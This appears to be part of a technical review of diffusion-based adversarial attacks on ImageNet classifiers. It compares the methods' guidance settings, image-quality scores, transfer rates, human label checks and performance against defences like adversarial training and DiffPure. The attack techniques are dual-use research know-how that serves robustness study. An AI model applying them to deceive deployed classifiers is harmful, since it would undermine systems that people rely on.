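| Guidance scale | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ViT-H |
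|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38%, 233.5 | 46%, 223.4 | 30%, 224.7 |
| 50 | 62%, 242.4 | 70%, 244.5 | 38%, 240.0 |
| 100 | 86%, 266.5 | 94%, 269.2 | 52%, 242.2 |
| 200 | 96%, 319.0 | 96%, 319.4 | 86%, 281.3 |

With ResNet-50, going from 20 to 100 raises attack success by 48 points and FID by 33. The last doubling raises success by 10 points and FID by another 52.5. With Inception-v3, the last doubling fools the classifier on just one more picture out of 50 and raises FID by 50.

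The images don't become more like known natural errors either. With ResNet-50, FID to ImageNet-A rises from 280.5 to 326.2. Average transfer to the eight other classifiers does improve, from 33% to 63%. The largest gain comes in the last doubling, where FID also worsens fastest, and distortion would explain both.

Collins and colleagues also recorded the size of the classifier's gradient during generation. At low scales it had not settled by the end of the run, while at high scales it fell smoothly to zero as the image entered the adversarial class. Because NatADiff normalises the gradient, it pushes at full strength even then, and reducing the push at that point could preserve some image fidelity.

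Another way to raise the success rate is to retry from fresh noise at the same scale, instead of from the same noise at a higher scale. This would sacrifice the least image fidelity, because keeping the first success changes only the proportion of errors. If attempts were independent, three tries at scale 50 would fool ResNet-50 about 95% of the time, almost as often as one try at scale 200. The gain would be smaller in practice because some pairs of classes are harder than others. Retrying also favours pictures that Stable Diffusion drew badly. At scale 20 these may account for most of the successes, since the other classifiers misclassify almost as many of the pictures as ResNet-50 does.

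The published settings for the sweep at scale 50 match those for the main experiment, but NatADiff fooled ResNet-50 62% of the time in the sweep and 96.9% of the time in the main experiment. Perhaps the sweep ran without the automatic retries.

### Why image quality collapses on ViT-H

With random adversarial classes, NatADiff's images for ViT-H have an FID of 88.0 and an Inception Score of 15.3, compared with 66.5 and 26.0 for ResNet-50. (The Inception Score is high when a classifier recognises each image confidently and the images cover many classes.) With similar adversarial classes, the ViT-H results improve to an FID of 53.9 and an Inception Score of 31.9.

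Collins and colleagues attribute the collapse to ViT-H's more accurate boundaries between unrelated classes. If ViT-H classifies hardly any plausible school buses as toilet paper, the diffusion model has few realistic images to steer toward, and its outputs are dominated by visible artefacts. In terms of the bound, the base error rate for such a pair is tiny, so the minimum loss of fidelity is very large.

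The guidance settings probably contribute as well. For ViT-H the guidance scale starts at 100 and rises by 50 after each failure, so the fifth attempt uses 300. For ResNet-50 it starts at 50 and gets no higher than 110.

Plain adversarial guidance avoided the collapse. With random adversarial classes, it fooled ViT-H on 92.6% of pictures, with an FID of 48.5. An attack can therefore fool ViT-H without obvious damage to the pictures, most likely through hidden perturbations that barely affect FID. The damage appears when the attack suppresses those perturbations and has to rely on visible changes.

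### The settings of ScoreAdv

Huang and Tang varied four settings of ScoreAdv on ResNet-50 and found the same trade-off. A higher guidance scale raised the success rate, but too high a scale damaged the images. Steering during more of the final denoising steps had a similar effect.

Running the process for more rounds also made the attack more successful, but updating the starting noise too many times damaged the images. A few rounds were enough for a high success rate. The scale of the noise update mattered less than the main guidance scale, because the update is not used in the first round.

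This update shifts the starting noise away from its standard normal distribution. Shifting it by a vector $d$ gives a KL divergence of $\|d\|^2/2$ nats from that distribution. A shift of length 3 gives 4.5 nats, more than sampling only natural errors gives in the one-dimensional example. Drawing new noise for each round would avoid this divergence, but it would also discard what the previous round found.

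### Removing the push along the score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DPAC*, trace the loss of quality to one component of the classifier's gradient. Their argument starts from the cost of a single push. A denoising step draws from a Gaussian with variance $\sigma_t^2$, and moving its mean by $d_t$ costs $\|d_t\|^2/(2\sigma_t^2)$ nats. Adding up the steps gives the divergence between steered and unsteered runs:

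$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{run}}=\mathbb E\sum_t\frac{\|d_t\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

AdvDiff shifts the mean of each denoising step by $s\,\sigma_t^2 g$, so the KL divergence between the guided and unguided steps is $s^2\sigma_t^2\|g\|^2/2$. Doubling the scale quadruples this divergence if the gradients stay the same. In the one-dimensional example, the halfway step has a gradient of 3.93 and a variance of 0.01, which gives a divergence of 0.077 nats.

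Lee and colleagues derive the continuous-time version of this sum and connect it to FID. The finished pictures can't diverge by more than the whole runs do. Suppose also that the distribution of unsteered pictures satisfies a condition called Talagrand's inequality, with constant $C$, and that FID's feature network changes its output by at most $L$ per unit of change in the picture. Then the FID between steered and unsteered pictures obeys

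$$\sqrt{\mathrm{FID}}\le L\sqrt{2C\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{run}}}+\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ allows for features that aren't exactly Gaussian. A cheap run therefore guarantees a low FID, although $C$ can be enormous for pictures that form well-separated clusters. An expensive run needn't have a high FID.

The next step concerns direction. The score $r=\nabla\log p(x_t)$ points toward more probable images. A push along it, or against it, changes how probable the image is, while a push at right angles leaves the probability the same to a first approximation. DPAC keeps only the second part of the classifier's gradient $g$ and scales it to a fixed length $\eta$:

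$$u=g-\frac{g\cdot r}{r\cdot r}\,r,\qquad x'_{t-1}=x_{t-1}+\eta\,\frac{u}{\|u\|}$$

In the one-dimensional example, this would remove the entire push because no direction is at right angles to the score, but a picture has thousands of such directions.

Lee and colleagues support the rule with a theorem about pushes that leave the distribution of images unchanged at every noise level. Among such pushes, it identifies the cheapest one that improves the attack by a given amount. The trouble is that an unchanged distribution also has an unchanged success rate. Let $v$ be such a push, which means that $\nabla\cdot(pv)=0$, and let $\psi(x)$ be the expected final loss from a noisy image $x$. To first order, the effect on the attack at each moment is proportional to

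$$\int p\,v\cdot\nabla\psi\,dx=-\int\psi\,\nabla\cdot(pv)\,dx=0$$

So no push of this kind can achieve the required improvement, and the set of pushes that the theorem optimizes over is empty. DPAC's actual rule can still work because it is cruder. It moves each image along a surface of equal probability, but images can crowd into one part of that surface, which raises the success rate. This crowding changes the distribution, as the lower bound requires.

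Lee and colleagues compared DPAC with the same attack using the raw gradient, which they treat as a version of AdvDiff. They generated 1,300 images per setting from 100 ImageNet classes, used the same starting noise for both attacks, and steered only during the last 20% of 200 steps. The adversarial class was the next one in ImageNet's numbering, which is often a related animal.

| Push per step | Raw gradient: success | FID | DPAC: success | FID |
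|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 35.35 | 50.1% | 35.74 |
| 1 | 100% | 34.98 | 97.9% | 34.58 |
| 2 | 100% | 34.66 | 100% | 33.90 |
| 5 | 100% | 39.90 | 99.9% | 35.09 |
| 10 | 100% | 69.37 | 99.6% | 44.89 |

DPAC's projection mainly protects against badly chosen settings. Lee and colleagues emphasise the last row, where a push of 10 with the raw gradient ruins the pictures and DPAC does much less damage. A push that strong is unnecessary, though, because a push of 1 already succeeds every time. At similar success rates of 97.1% and 97.9%, DPAC's FID is 0.77 points better, and its Inception Score is slightly worse (33.04 against 33.30).

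Lee and colleagues also report that DPAC uses about 66% less energy at every scale, measured on the gradient before rescaling. DPAC then rescales the gradient to a fixed length, so the image moves just as far. They acknowledge that applying the gradient this way breaks the exact link between energy and divergence, and offer energy only as a proxy. The link also requires fresh noise at each step, which standard DDIM doesn't add.

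The total amount of pushing seems to matter more than its direction. When DPAC ran for 50 denoising steps instead of 200, it pushed a quarter as often. At a push of 10, FID fell from 44.89 to 35.05, and the attack still succeeded 99.3% of the time.

### Switching guidance off when it has worked

VENOM, a method from Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues, directly limits the total guidance applied. It starts with guidance on, decodes the image after each guided step, and turns guidance off once the target model predicts the adversarial class. If later denoising undoes the error, VENOM turns guidance back on. After two failed attempts to generate the full image, it keeps guidance on more persistently.

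Each push also uses a running average of the gradients:

$$v_t=\beta\,v_{t+1}+(1-\beta)\,g_t,\qquad z'_{t-1}=z_{t-1}+s\,v_t$$

Here $z$ is the compressed image, and $\beta$ sets how slowly the average changes. Averaging preserves the direction that successive gradients share and shrinks their random parts. With $\beta=0.9$, the variance of independent random parts falls to about a twentieth. Since the loss of image fidelity grows with the square of the push, averaging could reduce that loss considerably.

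The switch has two weaknesses. VENOM runs the classifier on the decoded noisy image rather than the clean-image estimate, so the classifier's predictions may be unreliable in early steps. An attack that stops as soon as it fools one model may also leave the image barely past that model's decision boundary, where other models still classify it correctly.

Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues report that VENOM almost always fools the model that supplies the gradients, with better image quality than earlier diffusion attacks. Huang and Tang later measured success rates on ResNet-50 of 97.5% for VENOM and 97.6% for ScoreAdv. In transfer tests, VENOM's images fooled Inception-v3 almost as often as ScoreAdv's (45.8% against 46.7%), but ViT-B much less often (17.2% against 40.1%). VENOM's SSIM was also lower (0.715 against 0.832), though ScoreAdv has an advantage on this measure because it copies parts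 of the reference image.

### Securing the photograph before attacking it

An attack that edits a photograph can include a penalty for changing it, but the penalty conflicts with the aim of fooling the classifier. APA, the method in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, handles the two aims in separate stages.

In the first stage, APA trains a small set of extra weights (LoRA) to make the diffusion model better at predicting the noise in noisy copies of a single photograph. The model then tends to reproduce that photograph even from slightly altered starting noise. In the second stage, APA inverts the photograph and changes the resulting noise over ten iterations to raise the surrogate's loss, limiting how far each value can move. It also steers the last ten denoising steps, giving the surrogate a blend of the original photograph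 and the clean-image estimate, with more of the original when the estimate is still poor.

The researchers compared this with a one-stage version that used a penalty instead of the extra weights. As they strengthened the penalty, SSIM rose and the success rate fell. The two-stage version achieved a better combination of the two. Their main comparison used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and averaged success over nine other classifiers:

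| Attack | SSIM | LPIPS | Transfer success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only, no attack | 0.85 | – | 7.6% |
| ACA | 0.61 | 0.37 | 59.5% |
| APA, approximate gradient | 0.67 | 0.25 | 75.3% |
| APA, full gradient | 0.69 | 0.23 | 88.0% |
| APA, changing the prompt | 0.82 | 0.09 | 62.1% |

The two versions that change the noise beat ACA on both fidelity and success, so at least some of ACA's loss of fidelity was avoidable. Most of the gain in success seems to come from better gradients. APA's transfer rate was 48.3%, below ACA's, when it used the approximate gradient without step-by-step steering or averaging over intermediate pictures. Computing the gradient through all the denoising steps, instead of approximating it, then raised the rate from 75.3% to 88.0% without any loss of similarity.

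The last row shows that a trade-off remains within APA. Changing the prompt's embedding instead of the noise keeps the image much closer to the original but lowers transfer success by 26 points. The fidelity gain also depends on the measure. In Yuhang Chen and colleagues' comparison of unrestricted attacks, the full-gradient version had the worst FID.

### When to steer

Guidance applied early in sampling can still add a snowbank, for example, but the gradient is poor at that stage. Later guidance mostly changes texture.

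In the one-dimensional example, a push at step $t$ moves the average finished image by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ times its size. A push at step 700 of 1,000 loses about 92% of its effect, while one at step 200 loses 19%. Early pushes are also cheap, however, because they are small compared with the noise in the same step. Suppose an attacker wants to shift the finished images by 2 and may steer only from step $\tau$ onward. With the best schedule of pushes, the run costs

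$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{run}}=\frac{2^2}{2\,(1-\bar\alpha_\tau)}$$

When steering starts at step 700, the sampling process diverges from the unsteered one by 2.01 nats, practically the same as with steering throughout. When it starts at step 200, the divergence is 5.9 nats. The finished images have the same distribution in both cases, 2.0 nats from the original, so a larger divergence during sampling doesn't necessarily mean worse images. But it does mean larger disturbances relative to the noise, and a real denoiser, trained on undisturbed images, may handle those badly.

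A perfect diffusion model would remove about 99% of a hidden perturbation added 27 steps before the end of sampling, if the perturbation follows a pixel pattern whose standard deviation among real photographs is only 0.01. Applying guidance late in sampling therefore favours hidden perturbations over visible features, which may be why DPAC's success rate can reach 100% with so little change in FID.

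*Beyond Single Point Perturbation* (2026) criticises attacks that change only the initial latent image, because errors can accumulate over the remaining steps and make the picture less realistic. It proposes using intermediate steps as well.

In direct tests of timing, ScoreAdv and APA both became more successful but produced worse images as they steered more of the final steps. Steering more of these steps means both starting earlier and steering more times, so the tests can't separate the two effects. Comparing image quality across steering windows of different lengths at the same success rate would separate them.

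## Whether the pictures still show what their label says

Researchers normally compute an attack's success rate without looking at the pictures. For example, they prompt the diffusion model for a school bus and count every picture that the classifier labels as something else. Some of these pictures show a bus that the classifier mislabeled because of the steering. Others show a bus that it would have mislabeled without the attack. In the rest, the diffusion model generated something else, such as a snowplow, and the classifier labeled it correctly.

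### What people saw

Collins and colleagues showed 22 people 60 randomly chosen NatADiff pictures and asked whether each contained the true class, the adversarial class or neither. All the pictures were made with ResNet-50's gradients. People saw the true class in 91% of cases, the adversarial class in 7% and neither in 2%.

This is good evidence that most of the pictures keep their class. If the percentages held for all targeted NatADiff pictures, at least 88% would both fool ResNet-50 and show the true class (the 96.9% success rate minus 9%). That assumption is doubtful, though, because the study covered only 148 of the 1,000 classes, chosen to be easy to recognise because untrained people can't tell many of the others apart. It also pooled targeted and untargeted pictures. The untargeted version steers toward similar classes, where a small change is most likely to alter the true class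 and a layperson is least likely to notice.

The sample is also small. If everyone saw the same 60 pictures, 9% is about five pictures, and the standard error is nearly 4 percentage points however many people look at them. The question was lenient because it offered the true class as an answer, which is easier than naming the object unprompted, and because nobody could answer "both". A bus parked next to a snowplow would probably have counted as a bus. On the other hand, the study had no unsteered pictures for comparison, so some of the 9% may be failures Stable Diffusion would have produced without steering.

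Collins and colleagues call the whole 9% a label-flip rate, although strictly only the 7% are flips. They compare it with the 10% that Dai and colleagues found for AdvDiff on handwritten digits. The similarity means little, because a single pen stroke can turn a 3 into an 8, while turning a bus into a snowplow takes a lot of redrawing.

They also point out, correctly, that an attacker could look through the pictures and discard the flips. This makes flips a minor nuisance for an attacker, but it doesn't correct the published success rates.

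There is little other evidence from human judges. Song and colleagues had people label the GAN-made digits, which is a stricter test because nobody suggested the answer. In the SD-NAE work, the researchers judged their own pictures. Zhang and colleagues asked people to pick the altered picture from a pair, which tests realism, not whether the picture still shows its class. Huang and Tang ran no human study for ScoreAdv. The survey by Alotaibi and Ahmed scores attacks on success rate, transfer, number of queries, fluency of text and evasion of defences, so an attack could do well on all five even if its pictures don't show what their labels say.

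### How often classifiers fail without steering

In the comparison of transfer rates, nine classifiers got an average of 5.7% of the clean photographs wrong. That is the right baseline for an attack that edits those photographs. NatADiff doesn't start from photographs, so its baseline should be the error rate on Stable Diffusion's ordinary pictures. The first version of the NatADiff paper, from May 2025, contains that number for five classifiers:

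| Classifier | Errors on unsteered pictures |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 29.7% |
| ViT-H | 22.5% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 28.4% |
| Inception, adversarially trained | 29.4% |

So about a quarter of the pictures count as successes before any attack. This also explains why NatADiff seemed to fool every classifier about 30% of the time even at its weakest guidance scale.

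The 5.7% is unusually low even for photographs. ResNet-50 normally gets 20% to 24% of ImageNet's validation photographs wrong, but it got only 5.3% of these wrong. ViT-H, a much stronger classifier, got 10.9% wrong. Presumably someone had selected photographs that convolutional networks classify correctly.

How much of the reported transfer could the baseline explain? Let $b$ be the error rate before an attack and $a$ the error rate after it. If steering never repairs an error, the share of correctly classified pictures that it turns into errors is

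$$\frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

The table below applies this to the four classifiers above other than ResNet-50, which supplied the gradients. For DiffAttack and ACA, which edit photographs, $b$ is the error rate on the unedited photographs.

| Attack | Errors before | Errors after | Correct pictures turned into errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain guidance, targeted | 27.5% | 31.4% | 5% |
| Plain guidance, untargeted | 27.5% | 38.1% | 15% |
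| NatADiff, targeted | 27.5% | 52.8% | 35% |
| NatADiff, untargeted | 27.5% | 61.6% | 47% |
| DiffAttack | 6.8% | 38.5% | 34% |
| ACA | 6.8% | 49.5% | 46% |

Nearly nine-tenths of the apparent transfer of targeted plain guidance was present without steering, as was about half of targeted NatADiff's. After the correction, targeted NatADiff transfers as well as DiffAttack but much less well than ACA, and untargeted NatADiff transfers as well as ACA instead of clearly better. NatADiff still beats plain guidance by a wide margin, and that comparison is fair because both use the same diffusion model.

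The correction is rough. ACA passes each photograph through Stable Diffusion, which may itself cause some errors, so its true baseline is probably above 6.8%. But ACA also had to start from unusually easy photographs, which should be harder to turn into errors.

PGD's results depend heavily on the pictures it starts from. In the first version of the paper, Collins and colleagues evidently ran PGD on generated pictures, because the other classifiers' accuracy stayed within about two points of their accuracy on unsteered pictures. Inception-v3 got 30.2% of the perturbed pictures wrong in that version, but 11.8% in the later one, where PGD perturbed photographs. NatADiff's transfer rate hardly changed, but it went from twice PGD's to five times PGD's, mostly because PGD started from different pictures.

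Adjusting for such errors seems feasible even when an attack generates pictures from scratch, although they argued in the first version that it is not. One can run the same starting noise without steering and drop the cases that the classifier already gets wrong. SD-NAE did almost exactly this by keeping only starting noises that gave correctly labelled pictures.

Each study needs its own baseline. In VENOM's test with all 1,000 class names, ResNet-50's error rate was 60%, more than twice the 26.9% above. Different wording of ambiguous names is a likely cause. If a name produces a picture of something else, the error isn't the classifier's fault, and only people can judge how many of the errors behind the 26.9% are of this kind.

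### Two transfer rates for the same pictures

Collins and colleagues report that 60.1% of the targeted NatADiff pictures made with ResNet-50 fooled Inception-v3, while Huang and Tang report 18.7%. Both figures appear to describe the same pictures, so the difference is probably not due to a failed replication.

The first version of the NatADiff paper gives each classifier's accuracy and, separately, a success rate that counts only predictions of the chosen adversarial class. The later version counts any wrong label as a success:

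| Classifier | Any wrong label, first version | Any wrong label, later version | Adversarial class, first version | Huang and Tang's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 97.1% | 96.9% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Inception-v3 | 60.3% | 60.1% | 18.7% | 18.7% |
| ViT | 36.6% | 36.8% | 6.6% | 6.6% |

The last two columns match to the decimal. Huang and Tang also left NatADiff's entries blank for an MLP-Mixer and for SSIM, neither of which appears in the first version. They almost certainly copied the numbers instead of running the attack. They list the 6.6% under ViT-B, but the error rates match so closely that it seems to belong to ViT-H, the larger model in the later version.

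The 18.7% is probably not comparable with ScoreAdv's 46.7%. Huang and Tang define success as reaching the target class, but their other results make it doubtful that they counted this way. In their table, PGD pictures made with ResNet-50 succeed against Inception-v3 30.0% of the time. When Collins and colleagues counted only the target class, the same kind of attack succeeded 0.0% of the time. The table also includes DiffAttack, which doesn't aim at a target class. Most likely, the table counts any wrong label as a success for every attack except NatADiff.

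The like-for-like figure for NatADiff would then be about 60%, which is higher than ScoreAdv's. The comparison still isn't fair, because Inception-v3 misclassifies 29.7% of unsteered Stable Diffusion pictures, and Huang and Tang give no error rates for their clean photographs. Those error rates may be substantial for some target classifiers. The smaller Mixer misclassified 41.4% of the PGD pictures, while ViT-B misclassified only 13.3%, which suggests that the Mixer makes many mistakes on clean photographs too. ScoreAdv's high transfer rates to the Mixers would include those mistakes.

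### Which wrong label other classifiers choose

The stricter count also helps separate shared cues from distortion, because it measures how often other networks make the same mistake as ResNet-50. On average, the four other classifiers assigned the randomly chosen adversarial class to 15.3% of targeted NatADiff pictures, compared with 0.2% for plain guidance. This is the best evidence so far that NatADiff's pictures contain something several networks associate with the adversarial class. Steering raised the four classifiers' error rate by 25.3 percentage points, so the chosen class could account for about 60% of the added errors.

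But label flips would produce the same agreement. ViT-H gave the adversarial class to 6.6% of the pictures, and people in the human study saw that class in 7% of theirs. ViT-H may therefore have been correct every time it agreed with ResNet-50. Flips at that rate would leave about 12 of Inception-v3's 18.7 points unexplained. These comparisons are rough because the human study used easier classes and included untargeted pictures. Showing people the pictures that ViT-H gave the adversarial class would take an afternoon and settle the question.

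The count also helps to explain the pictures made with ViT-H's gradients, which transfer well but often have visible artefacts. ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and their two adversarially trained counterparts misclassified 72.1% of these pictures, compared with 28.6% of unsteered ones, but chose the adversarial class for only 11.2%, about a quarter of the added errors. Most of the added errors were therefore spread over other labels, as one would expect from distortion.

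This test works only with random adversarial classes, because classifiers confuse similar classes anyway. Even plain guidance toward a similar class led the other four classifiers to choose that class 12% of the time.

### What the quality scores can miss

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a success rate doesn't reveal which pictures are distorted or show something other than their label, and suggest that measures of image quality can. These measures can detect some distortion, but none of the usual ones uses the intended label, so a picture of the wrong thing can still score well.

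The first version of the NatADiff paper gives scores for unsteered pictures as well as for attacks, which makes it possible to see how the scores behave:

| Pictures | Inception Score (higher is better) | FID to validation photographs | FID to ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 70.5 | 27.2 | 86.6 |
| Plain guidance on ResNet-50, targeted | 57.6 | 27.6 | 70.2 |
| NatADiff on ResNet-50, targeted | 37.2 | 42.8 | 53.8 |
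| NatADiff on ResNet-50, untargeted | 64.6 | 30.2 | 73.6 |
| NatADiff on Inception-v3, untargeted | 71.1 | 29.6 | 77.2 |
| NatADiff on ViT-H, targeted | 19.0 | 66.3 | 70.4 |

FID measured against ordinary photographs hardly changes when images contain hidden perturbations. Plain guidance fooled ResNet-50 almost every time but raised FID by only 0.4. A good FID score therefore doesn't rule out the kind of attack that NatADiff is supposed to avoid.

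The numbers also can't be compared between tests. In the later version of the paper, targeted NatADiff has an FID of 66.5 instead of 42.8, although the classifiers' error rates suggest that the pictures are the same. A smaller sample could explain this, since it would raise FID and lower the Inception Score, which fell from 37.2 to 26.0. In that later test, the clean photographs had a worse FID (58.0) than the attacked pictures made with plain guidance (48.9), probably because the sets differed in size and variety.

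In both versions of the paper, the untargeted pictures are closer to ordinary photographs and the targeted ones are closer to ImageNet-A. Collins and colleagues attribute this to targeted NatADiff imitating natural errors, which often blend features of unrelated classes. That may be part of the reason, but a low FID to ImageNet-A is weak evidence of such blending. The ViT-H pictures have artefacts, yet they also score better on this measure than the untargeted ResNet-50 pictures. Plain guidance improved the score by 16 points over no steering while barely changing how the pictures look. Either a faint pattern can shift the features that FID uses, or the unsteered set differed in some other way.

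The two sets also cover different numbers of classes, 200 in ImageNet-A and all 1,000 in the NatADiff pictures, so part of the distance between them comes from what they depict. An attack can change that part by turning pictures of one class into pictures of another. Generating pictures of only the 200 ImageNet-A classes would make the comparison cleaner.

The Inception Score needs no photographs at all. It uses an Inception network's label probabilities $p(y\mid x)$ for each picture and their average $p(y)$ over the set:

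$$\mathrm{IS}=\exp\Big(\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big)$$

A confident label can raise the score even when it is wrong. Inception-v3 misclassified 99.5% of the untargeted NatADiff pictures made to fool it, yet they scored 71.1, slightly higher than the unsteered pictures. The attack may have raised the score simply by making a network of that design more confident. Conversely, a realistic picture that mixes two classes should lower the score, because the network should be less confident about its label.

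Another group of scores rates each picture on its own, without a reference. NIQE and BRISQUE use statistics of local contrast, and TReS is a neural network that predicts people's quality ratings. For NatADiff, BRISQUE rates the targeted ResNet-50 pictures better than clean photographs (12.3 against 18.1, where lower is better), but TReS rates them worse (76.0 against 88.6, where higher is better). NIQE gives nearly the same score to the damaged ViT-H pictures (4.9) and the ResNet-50 ones (4.8). Collins and colleagues note that these scores follow human judgements of quality more closely but don't test whether a picture fits in with ImageNet.

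When an attack edits a photograph, SSIM, LPIPS or pixel differences can measure how closely the result matches the original. A close match is decent evidence that the class has survived, so ScoreAdv's use of a reference image is an advantage here. But a poor match is not evidence that the class has changed. In Huang and Tang's comparison, a recolouring attack called NCF changed pixel values by a typical 45 out of 255, and changes that large can leave the class intact, as when a school bus is turned green.

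Similarity scores also can't distinguish a natural-looking change from a hidden perturbation. In the same comparison, the pixel attack S²I-FGSM has an SSIM of 0.830 and ScoreAdv has 0.832. PGD scores much lower, at 0.654, but its typical pixel difference is 16, which is impossible under the usual limit of 8. Either PGD ran with a looser limit or some other processing step altered the pictures.

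## How defences fare, and what training on the images achieves

Most defences assume that an attack makes small pixel changes to a clean photograph. A steered image may have no clean original, and the features that fool the classifier may be plainly visible. Defenders can train the classifier to withstand attacks or clean each image before classifying it.

### Training against pixel perturbations

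Adversarial training teaches a classifier on the worst version of each photograph within a fixed pixel distance:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights and $L$ for its loss. Training searches for the most damaging perturbation $\delta$ (the inner maximum), usually with a few gradient steps, and adjusts the weights so that the classifier still answers $y$ (the outer minimum). The formula minimises an average over training photographs, so individual photographs can still fail, and Collins and colleagues are too generous in describing it as a theoretical guarantee against the strongest possible perturbation. It also doesn't cover perturbations beyond the distance $\epsilon$.

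In the example with a visible feature $x$ and a hidden pattern $h$, the classifier's score depends on $4(x-2)+80h$. Training on small pixel changes should shrink the coefficient of 80 on $h$ but leave the decision boundary at $x=2$, so an image at $x=3$ would still get the wrong label.

Yuhang Chen and colleagues attacked four adversarially trained networks as well as their eleven ordinary ones. The table gives the accuracy that remains after each attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack:

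| Attack | Eleven ordinary networks | Inception-v3 | Inception-v3, adversarially trained | All four adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 39.4% | 34.5% | 42.6% | 43.9% |
| ACA | 38.6% | 32.8% | 35.4% | 35.4% |
| NatADiff | 34.3% | 30.1% | 33.6% | 34.5% |
| APA-GC | 17.7% | 12.4% | 14.9% | 16.5% |
| ZOsignSGD with runner-up guidance | 6.1% | 2.1% | 6.2% | 5.5% |

The two middle columns give the fairest comparison because their networks share a design. Adversarial training preserves between 2.5 and 8.1 points of accuracy, and it helps most against DiffAttack. NatADiff is about as effective against the defended networks as against the ordinary ones. It queries the defended network directly, so it can find any weaknesses that remain after training.

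Collins and colleagues got a similar result for transfer. Targeted NatADiff pictures made with ResNet-50 fooled Inception-v3 60.1% of the time and an adversarially trained Inception network 58.9% of the time. These defended networks date from around 2018 and were trained with one-step perturbations. Stronger training doesn't seem to help much, since AdvDiffuser reduced the ImageNet accuracy of some of the most robust networks of 2023 to under 1%.

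### Adding noise and removing it again

DiffPure, a defence from 2022, uses a diffusion model to clean a picture before classification. It adds noise to the attacked picture up to an early time step and then denoises it. The noise should swamp a faint perturbation but leave the larger shapes recognisable.

Suppose the defence adds noise up to step 100 of 1,000 and then removes it with a perfect diffusion model. A hidden pattern whose strength varies among real photographs with a standard deviation of 0.01 then loses 99.9% of its strength. In the one-dimensional example, an image at $x=3$ ends up at 2.69 on average and stays beyond the boundary 94% of the time. So purification should remove hidden perturbations and mostly preserve clear visible features.

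Purification also affects natural errors, because many of these errors lie just past the classifier's decision boundary. In the example, it corrects 42% of natural errors but turns an equal number of correctly classified images into errors, so the overall error rate stays at 2.3%. A fall in attack success after purification is therefore weaker evidence of a hidden perturbation than it may seem.

Collins and colleagues purified pictures from several attacks on ResNet-50. The last two columns average the eight networks whose gradients the attacks didn't use:

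| Attack | ResNet-50, before | ResNet-50, after | Other eight, before | Other eight, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.4% | 21.9% | 7.3% | 22.4% |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 23.5% | 8.2% | 23.6% |
| DiffAttack | 92.5% | 45.9% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| ACA | 78.8% | 60.8% | 49.6% | 56.8% |
| Plain guidance, targeted | 99.6% | 35.0% | 31.4% | 35.1% |
| Plain guidance, untargeted | 99.9% | 42.4% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
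| NatADiff, targeted | 96.9% | 56.3% | 51.8% | 51.6% |
| NatADiff, untargeted | 99.3% | 71.3% | 64.3% | 59.2% |

Purification causes errors of its own. Before purification, the PGD pictures hardly affected the other eight networks, but afterwards these networks misclassified 22.4% of them, a rise of 15 points. The test included no purified clean photographs, so this rise is the best available estimate of the damage. The damage was worse for NCF, the recolouring attack, which saw the other networks' error rate rise from 30.0% to 56.9%. Collins and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model can't recover the original from such unusual colours. Purification did much less damage to pictures made by plain guidance, perhaps because a diffusion model can easily restore an image that another diffusion model generated.

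After purification, ResNet-50 does no worse against PGD, AutoAttack and targeted plain guidance than the networks these attacks never used. Purification seems to have removed everything aimed specifically at ResNet-50, as we would expect if these attacks rely on hidden perturbations.

For targeted NatADiff, purification shrinks the gap between ResNet-50 and the other networks from 45 points to 5, while cropping and rotating the same pictures left most of it in place. The gap could come from a pattern that purification removes but cropping does not, or the pictures could lie only just past ResNet-50's decision boundary. After purification, untargeted NatADiff still has a gap of 12 points and the highest success rate in the table.

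Collins and colleagues see this resistance as further evidence that NatADiff's images resemble natural errors. But the images that still fool the classifier after purification also include some that Stable Diffusion generated badly, which purification would not be expected to repair.

None of these attacks took the purifier into account. Diff-PGD, which optimises through a denoiser, still succeeded 88% of the time against a similar defence.

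### ScoreAdv against nine defences

Huang and Tang tested a wider range of defences. Three are classifiers trained on perturbed images. One of these, AdvProp, keeps separate internal statistics for clean and perturbed images during training. Three others process each incoming picture by resizing and padding it at random, reducing the number of colour levels, or taking a vote over many noisy copies. The last three clean the picture with a super-resolution network, a network trained to remove perturbations (NRP), or DiffPure.

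For the cleaning methods Huang and Tang report the drop in success from the undefended Inception-v3, which the table converts into the success that remains:

| Defence | PGD | DiffAttack | AdvDiffuser | AdvDiff | ScoreAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Inception-v3) | 94.2% | 88.5% | 89.1% | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| AdvProp | 59.5% | 76.5% | 74.9% | 81.0% | 83.6% |
| Adversarially trained Inception-v3 | 30.8% | 44.8% | 46.2% | 56.1% | 57.6% |
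| Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet | 19.0% | 31.6% | 32.9% | 44.9% | 48.1% |
| Random resizing and padding | 15.9% | 24.5% | 20.8% | 49.1% | 52.4% |
| Fewer colour levels | 17.3% | 23.7% | 22.9% | 44.4% | 46.3% |
| Vote over noisy copies | 36.7% | 54.8% | 53.5% | 71.2% | 73.8% |
| Super-resolution | 68.1% | 55.6% | 64.1% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| NRP | 44.6% | 46.3% | 59.5% | 62.8% | 68.1% |
| DiffPure | 43.0% | 54.4% | 55.7% | 71.0% | 74.7% |

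ScoreAdv performs best against every defence in the table, with AdvDiff always close behind. Huang and Tang attribute this to both methods alternating between denoising and pushing toward the adversarial class. But AdvDiffuser also alternates, and it does at best about half as well against resizing or fewer colour levels. Its weaker results may have more to do with running a full PGD attack in each step, where the other two make a single gradient shift.

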